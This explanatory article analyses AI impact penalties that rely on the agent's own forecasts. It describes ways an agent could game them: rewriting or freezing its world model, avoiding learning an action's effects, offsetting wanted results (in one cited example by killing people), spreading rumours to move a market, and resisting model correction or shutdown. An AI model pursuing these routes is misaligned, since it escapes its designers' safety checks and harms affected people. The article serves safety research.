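# When an AI's impact penalty depends on its own forecasts of the world

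## Impact penalties and the forecasts inside them

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's reward that grows with how much the agent changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed it to guard against side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and nobody can list in advance everything else the robot should leave alone. A penalty on any change would discourage the robot from breaking the vase even if the designer never mentioned it.

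An impact penalty measures change against a baseline, usually the course the world would have taken had the agent done nothing. Nobody ever observes that course, so it has to be predicted, and in most designs the agent's own model of the world makes the prediction. The size of the penalty therefore depends on a forecast from the system the penalty is meant to restrain. An agent can lower its penalty by causing less change, but it may also be able to do so by altering the forecast or by pushing the world towards it. In some settings, the forecast itself affects the outcome it predicts.

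These side effects are mostly mundane. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of eleven large language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one type of task, the user asks to move a meeting to 11am, and the model may also send unsolicited invitations to outside partners. The model made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was only slightly lower, at 12.8%, among runs that met the user's goal. This benchmark needs no forecast because a program checks the model's actions against an explicit list of permitted changes for each task, whereas impact penalties are for situations in which nobody can supply such a list.

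### The formula and its parts

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the penalised objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the agent's score on its task, such as the number of paperclips made or spam messages caught. R is the penalty, which rises with impact, μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task, and U is the total that the agent tries to maximise. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper bound and R to have none, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited disruption. Choosing μ is difficult because, they warned, the range of values that make the agent useful but safe might be very narrow or might not exist. In that case, the obvious procedure of starting with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful, would take the agent from idle to dangerous in one step.

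R has three parts, which the review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) treats as separate problems. The baseline is the state or course of the world used for comparison. The deviation measure turns the difference between the baseline and the actual world into a number. The agent's internal world model predicts what would follow from each of its possible actions.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the three baselines in common use.

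- The starting-state baseline is the world as it stood when the agent began. It counts every change since then, including changes the agent had no part in, and so gives the agent a reason to hold the world still.
- The never-deployed baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had stayed off, or had done nothing from its first step onward. It leaves out changes that would have come anyway, but it goes on penalising a wanted effect for as long as the effect lasts, so the agent can gain by undoing its own work (offsetting).
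- The step-by-step baseline restarts the comparison at every move, setting the world after the agent's latest action beside the world in which it paused for that one step. Each action then counts once, although for an agent driving on a winding road the do-nothing outcome is a crash, and next to a crash some spilt coffee does not register.

Krakovna and colleagues also introduced relative reachability, one of the two best-known deviation measures. It is the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. The other measure, attainable utility preservation, comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It is the total change, up or down, in how well the agent could do at a set of other goals. These goals need not be sensible. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to discourage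 side effects in their small grid worlds.

A simpler deviation measure shows where the forecast enters. In an invented example, a purchasing agent buys grain for a food company. Without the agent, the price of grain would rise 4% over the month. The agent's buying adds 3 percentage points, so the price rises 7%. R is the squared gap, in points, between the outcome and the do-nothing forecast, which is the world model's prediction of what would happen if the agent took no action, and μ is 1. If the world model correctly predicts 4%, the penalty for buying is (7 − 4)² = 9, and the agent buys only when the grain adds more than 9 to u. An order half the size, adding 1.5 points, would carry a penalty of 2.25.

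With a starting-state baseline, the full purchase in the same month would incur a penalty of 7² = 49, and an agent that bought nothing would still incur 4² = 16 for a price rise it did not cause. A do-nothing baseline is meant to avoid penalizing the agent for such changes, which is why designers accept the forecast it requires.

### Why a do-nothing baseline needs a forecast

The market's records show the 7%, but nobody could have recorded the 4%, because the month happens only once and the agent was buying during it.

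Experiments on impact penalties have mostly hidden this difficulty because they use simulated worlds that can be rerun. Krakovna and colleagues used what they called a perfect environment model to simulate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and they named reliance on a simulator as an obstacle to scaling the method. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested also had perfect models.

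Turner and colleagues built one agent without an explicit model. It learned Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. For each auxiliary goal, the penalty is the absolute difference between the Q-value of the action under consideration and the Q-value of doing nothing. The do-nothing Q-value is still a forecast, but it assumes only one step of inaction, followed by the best possible play for the auxiliary goal. In one test world, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the single auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch now should incur a large penalty, because the alternative is shutdown. But the Q-value of pausing now assumes that the agent will disable the switch one step later, so the two values differ by only 1. Comparison with an actual shutdown would give a difference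 of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future reward at each step. At the default setting of 0.996, that is 250. The model-free agent failed this test. Turner and colleagues describe a repair that uses a model to simulate several steps of inaction after both the action and the pause, which brings back the explicit forecast.

The never-deployed baseline is even harder to forecast, because the forecast has to include what people would do about the agent's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if their AI failed to start, its builders would probably just try to switch it on again. Similarly, a food company without its purchasing agent would still need grain, and a human buyer might order it instead. The designer has to define whether the 4% includes those orders, and the world model has to forecast correctly under that definition.

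### Three gaps that look alike

Once a forecast is involved, "the difference from the baseline" can mean three things, and they respond to different facts.

*Forecast against forecast* compares the world model's prediction if the agent acts (7%) with its prediction if the agent doesn't act (4%). The agent can compute this difference before it does anything, and the calculation doesn't use anything it observes afterwards.

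*Outcome against do-nothing forecast* sets what the price really did beside the predicted 4%. The grain example uses this version.

*Outcome against expected outcome* compares what the price did with what the agent predicted it would do, given the orders the agent actually placed. The difference is ordinary prediction error, which engineers train world models to reduce.

The table shows all three, squared, for five versions of the month. The true effect of buying is 3 points in every version, so an accurate penalty would be 9 when the agent buys and 0 when it does not.

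| What happens | Forecast against forecast | Outcome against do-nothing forecast | Outcome against expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys and everything goes as predicted | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The agent buys, and an unforeseen strike adds 2 points | 9 | 25 | 4 |
| The agent does nothing, and the strike adds 2 points | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The agent buys, and both its forecasts are 2 points too high | 9 | 1 | 4 |
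| The agent buys, but its model predicts that buying adds only 1 point | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The forecast-against-forecast penalty is robust to bad luck. It stays at 9 despite the strike, and any error common to both predictions cancels in the subtraction. But if the world model underestimates the agent's own effect, as in the last row, the penalty shrinks too, whatever the market does.

A model can make that kind of error even if it predicts events well. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) used simulated robot tasks to test separately how well a world model predicts states and how well it predicts the effects of actions. They retrained only the part of the model that predicts the next state, each time on 100,000 interactions, and varied where the interactions came from. One version learned from expert demonstrations and another from the same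 kind of demonstrations with random noise in the actions. They then changed an action slightly and compared the predicted effect with the true one. The two versions were about equally accurate at predicting states, but the version trained on noisy data was better at predicting the effect of the change, by about 16% when the task was to push a cube and about 48% when it was to insert a peg. A purchasing agent that learns from its own trading history has data more like the demonstrations without noise, because the history contains few months in which the agent did something unusual for it, such as staying out of the market.

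Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a model directly on the difference between the outcomes of actions. They run paired simulations that share the same random events, so everything the action does not affect cancels before learning begins. In physics simulations, their model ranked actions better than models that predict whole futures. This is close to what a penalty that compares one forecast with another requires, but it depends on having paired simulations. Gaggar and colleagues' test has the same limit, since it has to return the world to exactly the same state and try a different action, which is impossible in a grain market.

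A penalty that compares two forecasts can therefore be distorted by anything that changes or limits what the world model contains. The agent can also shrink the penalty by making sure the price would rise 7% even if it now stopped buying, which raises the do-nothing forecast to match the forecast for buying. The comparison is also less reliable when the do-nothing forecast is based on data from a time when the agent was active and other traders had adjusted to it.

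Comparing the outcome with the do-nothing forecast brings the actual market price into the penalty, but it also exposes the agent to luck. The agent's penalty is 25 instead of 9 when the strike happens, and 4 in a month when it did nothing. All the problems with the do-nothing forecast remain. In the fourth row, a forecast 2 points too high cuts the penalty for the same purchase from 9 to 1. The agent can now also lower its penalty by changing the outcome, pushing the price back towards 4% by whatever means it has. If other traders can read the forecast, it may move the price. If the agent keeps revising its baseline from past prices, the baseline will include the effects of its own earlier purchases.

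Comparing the outcome with the outcome the agent expected measures prediction error, not impact. An agent that predicts and causes a 7% rise receives no penalty, and neither does one that predicts and causes a 70% rise. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by learning more about the market, forcing the market to behave as predicted, or issuing self-fulfilling forecasts. The mistake is easy to make because, when the agent does nothing, this gap equals the gap between the outcome and the do-nothing forecast, as in the third row. A designer who tests the penalty on an idle agent would see no difference.

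Published proposals include examples of both real impact measures. Armstrong and Levinstein compare one forecast with another, as do Turner and colleagues. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also does this, comparing imagined action with imagined inaction and scoring both with its own value estimates. The basic formula of Krakovna and colleagues compares the state the agent has actually reached with a do-nothing state. Their step-by-step version combines the two approaches by predicting forward from the state actually reached, to catch effects that arrive late.

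### How the agent's beliefs entered the definition

Defining impact by the agent's own forecasts was a deliberate response to a difficulty. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked for help expressing reduced impact mathematically. In his set-up, a master AI writes the code for a second AI, the disciple, and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master calculates two probability distributions over future worlds, one assuming the code arrives and one assuming it does not. The disciple's impact is some measure of the difference between them.

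Chaos made impact hard to measure. Running any machine will sooner or later change the weather somewhere, so in a literal sense every action has an enormous impact. Armstrong dealt with this by having the master first estimate the probability of each outcome with the disciple, then the probability without it, and then subtract. If the master estimated the size of the difference directly, it would get a large answer whenever it expected some hurricane to strike in a different place, even with no idea where. But its probability of a hurricane in any particular place is almost the same in both cases, so the subtraction gives almost nothing.

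An early objection was that such an AI would still take huge measures to cancel the stray effects of its existence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the proposal, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs. Moving some electrons one way or another may alter the world a great deal, but the AI's probability for any given statement about the world is nearly the same either way, so it has nothing to cancel. He granted that building a goal on the AI's beliefs raises problems of its own. He was unsure whether they were fatal, but said they would at least narrow the proposal's uses, possibly so much that it would no longer be helpful. One such problem is that the penalty ignores not only butterfly effects but any effect the AI's world model cannot foresee.

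Armstrong and Levinstein later turned the sketch into a general framework. Their AI starts only if a signal, X, gets through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, and there is a tiny chance that the gas blocks it (¬X). They describe the world by a very long list of coarse variables, millions or billions of them, and their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If v stands for one possible set of values for the whole list, the simplest version of their penalty is

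R = max |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|,

which is the largest difference, over all possible v, between the probability of v given that the AI is on and its probability given that the AI is off. Nobody has to measure the variables. The AI only has to estimate the probabilities, and it will score well if the future it expects with itself in the world looks like the future it expects without.

P(v | ¬X) is an ordinary conditional probability, which gives what to expect on learning that the AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein chose it for simplicity over a causal notion of what would follow from switching the AI off. The two should nearly agree in their setup, because only random noise in the wire blocks the signal. A purchasing agent has no such wire. It is idle in months when it chose not to buy, perhaps because grain was plentiful, so the average price rise in those months is a poor guide to what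 would have happened in a month when it did buy, had it not bought.

Among the known issues at the end of their paper, Armstrong and Levinstein also note that the AI calculates R with its own probability module, and they ask what would happen if the AI modified that module.

### Work on the world model since 2023

For some years, few people studied the question. Naiff and Goel discussed the world model much more briefly than the baseline or the deviation measure because, to their knowledge, the literature on it was lacking. They saw two problems. As a world model improves, what counts as low impact under it may diverge from what humans consider low impact. And an agent that computes its own impact has an incentive to change its model until its impact looks low. They considered these problems as important as the choice of baseline, yet when they restated Armstrong and Levinstein's measure,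 they too had to assume, in a footnote, that the agent does not change its model.

That gap has only partly closed. Newer definitions of impact handle uncertainty better, but they keep the do-nothing course fixed or assume it away, so the penalised agent cannot change it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closest, adapting attainable utility preservation to an agent that sees only part of the world. Its penalty compares the average value of several auxiliary goals under the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. The paper also bounds the probability of a safety failure when the agent has learned its goals with some error. However, it defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the do-nothing belief equals the current belief. In the grain market, this amounts to resetting a starting-state baseline at every step, so the penalty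 counts the 4% change that would have happened anyway as the agent's effect.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. He defines its power as how far it can move events from the course they would take if the person acted unaided. In his model, the person's reliance on the advice can grow with use, but the unaided course stays fixed. Oberman lists this as a limitation, because people who rely on advice lose some of the skill they would need without it. After a few years, the fixed course is therefore based on skill the person no longer has.

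In other recent work, someone other than the agent makes the forecast. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, describe the world without the agent with a table of transition probabilities separate from those for any action the agent might take, including inaction. They set the threshold for harm at doing worse than that world, and they treat uncertainty about the table as the designer's. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but take the scores from outside evaluators.

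Developers have begun to use world models as a direct check on language-model agents. The world model predicts the result of a proposed action, and the prediction influences whether the agent goes ahead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving the predictions more influence does not steadily improve safety. The strictest use of them could make agents safer, but the benefit varied with the model and the environment. It also required much more computation, and agents sometimes finished fewer tasks.

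## Lowering the penalty by changing or limiting what the agent believes

An agent that computes its own impact penalty might lower it by getting the world wrong. Naiff and Goel raised this possibility in a few sentences and compared it to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward instead of doing its task. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The penalty comes from the agent's own world model.
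2. The agent can influence that model.
3. The agent ranks its plans by the penalty its model will report later, after any changes the plan makes to the model.

If all three hold, the agent gains from a false model. In the grain example, an accurate model predicts a price rise of 7% if the agent buys and 4% if it does not, so the penalty for buying is 9. If the agent first rewrites the model to predict 7% either way, the penalty falls to 0, but the purchase still pushes up the price as much as before.

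The first premise is true of most published designs. Overman and Bayati's is an exception, because outside evaluators supply the scores. Designs without an explicit world model still have the problem, because the Q-values they use instead are also the agent's own predictions.

The second premise is true in a weak sense of any agent that learns, since its actions affect what it observes. It is true in a stronger sense only if the agent can reach its own code or memory. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that careless definitions could make this easy. If the designer defines the probabilities in the penalty as whatever comes out of a particular box, the agent can change them by altering the box. If the designer defines the penalty loosely enough, the agent could also change it by altering the software that prepares the inputs. They saw a general reason for optimism, since an AI committed to low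 impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they were not fully reassured.

Designers can try to put the model out of the agent's reach. They would have less need to if the third premise were false.

### Judging plans by the present model

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. They showed that an agent's behaviour depends on which version of its goals it uses to judge the future. If it scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step, its best plan is to adopt goals that give every situation the top score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses the bug to set its own utility to 1 permanently. If the program scores the future by its present goals and foresees how changing them would affect its play,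 it keeps them, because a version of itself that gave every situation the top score would win fewer games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to world models in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They considered agents whose reward depends on their beliefs about the world, as an impact penalty does, and had the agent's present model evaluate every future step. A grain agent built this way gains nothing from the plan "rewrite the model, then buy". Its present model still predicts 7% with the purchase and 4% without, so the penalty is still 9. The plan scores even worse if the agent foresees that, with no penalty to restrain it, it might double the order and add 6 points to the price. Its present model would then put the penalty at 36.

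The result takes two forms. An agent that considers how a changed model would alter its later actions may want to preserve its current model, while an agent that plans as if its current model will guide all its later actions has no reason to influence the model. Both forms assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The privacy assumption fails if, for example, grain traders can read the agent's forecasts and act on them.

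So the third premise describes a design choice, but a common one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise the reward it receives at each step, creates the incentive to self-modify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same argument about reward tampering. A simple agent may only associate reward with doing what people want, while one that understands the world better can work out that it would get more reward by controlling the reward mechanism. If developers train a purchasing agent on u − μR and recompute R with the latest model at every step, training will strengthen any behaviour that lowers the reported penalty, even if the agent doesn't plan to deceive itself. That includes leaving errors in the model that keep the penalty low.

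### The model still has to learn

Present-model evaluation has a drawback: it treats an honest correction like any other change to the model. Suppose the agent's model predicts that buying adds 1 point to the price, when it actually adds 3. An order worth 5 to u then appears to yield 5 − 1 = 4. The developers plan to retrain the model, after which the agent would calculate a penalty of 9 and stop buying. The agent, judging by its present model, would expect the retraining to introduce an error and lose it 4 a month. An agent that takes account of its later actions therefore has a reason to resist. The agent that plans as if its model will never change would accept the correction but have no reason to seek one.

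Everitt and colleagues noted a similar problem in 2016. If an agent's goals change as it learns, and it judges the future by its present goals, it has an incentive to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

One possible solution is to treat the do-nothing outcome as an unknown fact and the model as evidence about it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions cannot alter. In the grain market, the fact would be that the price would have risen 4% if the agent had done nothing. An agent penalised for departing from the true figure cannot lower its penalty by believing the figure is 7%. Everitt and colleagues found that when an agent learns its reward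 this way, its only reason to influence its data is to make them more informative.

They also noted a difficulty with quantities that nobody ever observes, such as the do-nothing price. The agent cannot learn from data how its observations bear on such a quantity, so the designer has to specify the connection. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may sincerely learn the wrong baseline.

### What a false model costs

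Naiff and Goel thought the incentive to tamper with a world model was even greater than the incentive to tamper with reward, because a false model also helps the agent achieve its goals in the real world. Faking the reward gives the agent a high score but no grain, whereas faking the penalty lets it get the grain. If an order is worth 6 under u and the accurate penalty is 9, the agent does not buy. If its model instead predicts that buying adds only 1 point, the penalty is 1 and the agent buys.

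Measured by the accurate u − μR, the purchase is a loss of 3, so an agent that judges by an accurate present model would avoid any change that led to it. The purchase is a gain only for an agent that in effect pursues u and treats the penalty as an obstacle. Armstrong and Levinstein give some reason to expect such agents. They observe that R is a number the AI calculates for itself, not a utility function, and they argue that an agent will try to change any goal that is not a utility function. Naiff and Goel's comparison is therefore plausible for an agent with a penalty added as a constraint, but it does not hold for every agent with a penalty.

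The comparison also overlooks that model tampering damages the world model the agent uses to plan. Reward tampering leaves that model intact, and the argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* depends on the agent having a good one.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. Their agent pursues goals with up to n steps and succeeds at each at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. To find out what probability P it assigns to some result of an action, they give it a choice between two goals. One is to take the action n times and get the result at most k times, and the other is to get it more than k times. The agent has to commit to the goal it is likelier to achieve, so the value of k at which it switches reveals its estimate. The estimate differs from the true P by at most

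√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a result with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201. An agent with a badly wrong model must therefore fail at some long tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world.

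But a false belief about doing nothing may not make the agent worse at its task. The proof can recover an agent's beliefs about an action only if the agent is good at goals that require taking that action many times, and nobody gives a purchasing agent goals that require it to sit idle. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. If the agent uses its do-nothing forecast only to compute the penalty, it can believe 7% instead of 4% and still predict the results of every purchase correctly. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also allows agents to be badly wrong about rare events, and it guarantees nothing about an agent that pursues only immediate results.

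The error can make the agent worse at its task. If the agent could postpone an order until next month, believing that the price will rise 7% even without its purchases would make it buy too early. But when the agent is going to buy anyway, the false forecast doesn't hurt its performance, and its purchases prevent it from seeing the price that would prove the forecast wrong.

### Penalties the agent avoids by not looking

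An agent can also keep its penalty low without believing anything false, if the penalty depends on what it can foresee. Armstrong's 2012 proposal works this way, because it subtracts one forecast from the other. Arbital's reference page *Low impact* instead describes a penalty that directly estimates the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's plan and the outcome of doing nothing.

Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of 100 towns, each equally likely. If the agent acts, it disturbs the air enough to send the storm to a random town, regardless of where it would otherwise have gone. Each town is still equally likely to be hit.

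Each town's forecast risk is 1% with or without the action, so the absolute differences between the two forecasts add up to 0 across all the towns.

We can represent each outcome as a list of 100 numbers, with 1 for the town the storm hits and 0 for the rest. If the storm hits different towns in the two outcomes, the lists differ in two places and the distance is 2, the maximum; if it hits the same town, the distance is 0. The towns differ with probability 0.99, so the expected distance is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

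Now suppose the agent can steer the storm to a town of its choice. That town's risk rises by 0.99 and the other 99 towns' risks fall by 0.01 each, so the forecasts differ by 1.98. The expected distance is also 1.98, because the storm had a 1% chance of hitting that town anyway.

| What the agent does | Difference between forecasts | Expected distance between outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
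| Moves the storm at random | 0 | 1.98 |
| Steers the storm to a chosen town | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The expected distance does not distinguish an accident from an attack. Since almost any action disturbs the weather eventually, almost any action would incur nearly the full penalty, and the agent would choose among actions as if there were no penalty. Arbital's page warns that an AI with a crude world model might see few effects from its actions and behave carefully in training, then lose that restraint when its model improved enough to show that everything affects everything.

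*Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a list posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that has to cool a data centre. Cooling it in the normal way would move some hurricanes around. The AI could instead direct the same number of hurricanes at industrial countries, so that they emit less greenhouse gas and the centre becomes easier to cool. A penalty based on the difference between forecasts distinguishes the two plans, provided that the AI can foresee where its hurricanes will go.

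That proviso gives the agent a reason to avoid learning what its action will do. Suppose the action in the storm example adds 5 to u, and μ = 1. The agent could run a weather simulation to learn which town the storm will hit if it acts. If it doesn't run the simulation, its penalty is 0 and its total is 5. If it does, its forecast for acting narrows to a single town, while its do-nothing forecast stays at 1% for each town. Whichever town it is, the penalty is 1.98 and the total falls to 3.02. The agent can work this out in advance, so it will run the simulation only if knowing the town would add more than 1.98 to u.

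Present-model evaluation does not solve this problem. If the agent scores its plans by the forecasts it held before the simulation, it has no reason to avoid running the simulation, but it also incurs no penalty for going ahead once it knows which town the storm will hit. If it updates the forecasts, it again has a reason to avoid running the simulation.

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that behaved similarly, although it was learning a reward rather than a penalty. In a small grid world, it could collect money, worth 10 if the correct career was banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if the correct career was doctor. It could ask a parent which career was correct, and until it asked, it gave half weight to each. Both parents would have said "doctor". The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking, which earned a nominal score of 4.9 but −0.1 by the correct reward. Asking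 its father and then fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.7.

An agent does not always benefit from staying ignorant. Suppose the grain agent thinks that buying will add either 1 point or 5 points to the price, with equal probability, and that a free test would show which. Without the test, the expected effect is 3 points and the penalty is 9. After the test, the penalty for buying is either 1 or 25, which averages 13, but the agent can cancel the order if the test shows a 5-point effect.

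| Value of the order to u | Expected total without the test | Expected total with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | 21 | 17 |

The agent prefers to test orders worth less than 17 and to leave more valuable ones untested. If an order is worth more than 25, the agent would buy it regardless of the test result, so the test could only raise its penalty. If the penalty depended on the actual effect, buying without the test would carry an average penalty of 13, and testing would never leave the agent worse off.

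Ignorance lowers the penalty here because the penalty squares the gap. If the penalty were the gap itself, it would be 3 without the test and average 3 with it. In the storm example, ignorance lowers the penalty even without squaring, because the action might move the storm towards any given town or away from it, and these possible changes cancel out.

### Whether unforeseeable effects should count

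Armstrong and Levinstein defend leaving out effects the AI cannot foresee. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for the winner, Alice, instead of Bob, partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that the breakfast should not count as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. They add that an AI's limited foresight helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones, because when the AI cannot predict an outcome well, it will assign that outcome similar probabilities whether or not the AI is present.

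The defence is weaker if the AI knows how the voter will react. The LessWrong list questions whether even close calls should be exempt, because an agent allowed to settle many of them could put a great deal of pressure on important features of the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses beliefs about the world with the world itself. On Arbital, he asks whether it would be acceptable to release poison into the environment as long as one did not know who would be harmed.

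How well the example works depends on how the penalty compares forecasts. Suppose a poison will certainly kill one of a town's 100 residents, chosen at random, and nobody would die without it. Unlike the storm, which only changes who suffers, the poison adds a death. If the penalty were the largest change in any one resident's chance of dying, it would be only 0.01. But Armstrong and Levinstein compare whole outcomes, and the outcome in which nobody dies goes from certain to impossible. Adding up the differences over all outcomes gives the maximum penalty of 2, even though the agent doesn't know who will die.

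The agent also gains nothing by not testing the poison. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the substance is deadly, its penalty is 0.02. A test would raise the penalty to 2 in 1% of cases and lower it to 0 in the rest, so the average would still be 0.02. If the test showed that the substance was deadly, the agent could then avoid releasing it.

Yudkowsky's objection is stronger in the storm example. People in the town the storm hits are harmed because the agent acted, but the agent receives no penalty because it chose not to run the simulation. Armstrong and Levinstein's defence applies to effects that nobody could have foreseen, but their penalty also leaves out effects that the agent could have foreseen and did not.

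Another of their measures partly fixes this problem. The AI estimates how far apart the two forecasts would be if an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power made them from the same background information. The AI then can't lower its penalty by thinking too little, though it may still be able to lower it by observing too little. But the more of the weather the ideal reasoner could predict, the closer the penalty for any action would come to 1.98, whether or not the AI meant to move the storm.

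## Making the world match the forecast

An agent whose forecast is honest and fixed can still lower its penalty by acting on the world. In the grain example, if the agent buys and then brings the price rise down from 7% to the forecast 4%, the penalty falls from 9 to 0. It could do this by helping farmers get more grain to market, or by spreading a rumour that frightens other buyers away and leaves them short of grain. Both methods reduce the penalty equally because it depends only on the price.

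### Undoing the effects people wanted

Offsetting, or counteracting an effect to return the world to the baseline, is dangerous when the effect was the purpose of the task. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The do-nothing forecast includes deaths from cancer, so a successful cure lowers the death rate below the forecast. The AI then kills enough people to keep the yearly death statistics constant.

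The cure earns the same u whether or not the killings follow, so the two plans differ only in R. Because R is lower with the killings, the plan that includes them scores higher, and lowering μ does not change this unless μ reaches 0.

The example assumes that the AI tracks only the total number of deaths. If it also tracked who died and how, killing strangers would add new deviations from the forecast. But the world closest to the forecast would then be one in which the cured patients die at about the time cancer would have killed them.

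Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would prevent this, but Yudkowsky argues that it would allow too much. If the task is to paint all cars pink, an AI might use paint made of self-replicating machines, and their later spread would also follow from completing the task. The designer would have to decide that people noticing their pink cars is acceptable and the spread of the machines is not, and impact penalties were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Yudkowsky's fallback is to permit a short list of consequences, such as people feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources, and to penalise everything else. This could work for tasks whose benefits are few enough to list.

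### The conveyor-belt tests

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested for this behaviour in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end of the belt, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and an agent that offsets will then put it back on.

In another, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the sushi off the belt. Knocking it off is interference, which means acting to stop something that would otherwise have happened, for a reason unrelated to the task.

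The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues scaled the scores so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for offsetting or interference. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that treats a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (takes the sushi) | High |
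| Never deployed | Near 1 | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Step by step | Near 1 | High |

With the starting-state baseline, the customer's meal counts as a loss because nobody can return to a state where the sushi is uneaten. In the never-deployed baseline, the vase is broken, so the agent incurs a penalty for every step on which the vase is intact.

Both failures occurred even though Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best for each agent. In the vase world, a small weight doesn't help because the agent has already collected its 50 points, so only the penalty still affects its choices. One version of relative reachability did avoid offsetting, even with the never-deployed baseline. It counted only permanent losses, so moving the vase incurred no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset. But it also ignored every side effect that someone could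 reverse.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with attainable utility preservation. Their agent with a never-deployed baseline put the vase back, the one with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the one with a step-by-step baseline did neither. All three had perfect forecasts of what would happen if they did nothing, so better forecasting would not have prevented either failure.

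### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

The step-by-step baseline prevents offsetting by counting each action once. In the grain market, buying adds a penalty of 9. If the agent then does nothing, the price will rise 7%, so bringing the rise back down to 4% is a new change of 3 points and adds another 9. The total penalty is 18 for buying and offsetting, compared with 9 for buying alone, so the agent doesn't offset. This removes its reason to spread the rumour, but also leaves it with no reason to help the farmers.

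*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A step-by-step penalty that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door does not remove that penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. With a never-deployed baseline, the agent would have a reason to close it.

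The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, because they were only a by-product of getting to the shop, but it should leave the rescued vase alone, because saving it was the goal. Neither baseline distinguishes between these cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the never-deployed baseline and making the distinction in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the result lasts, such as with 1 point for every step on which the rescued vase is intact.

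Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that offsetting remains an unsolved problem.

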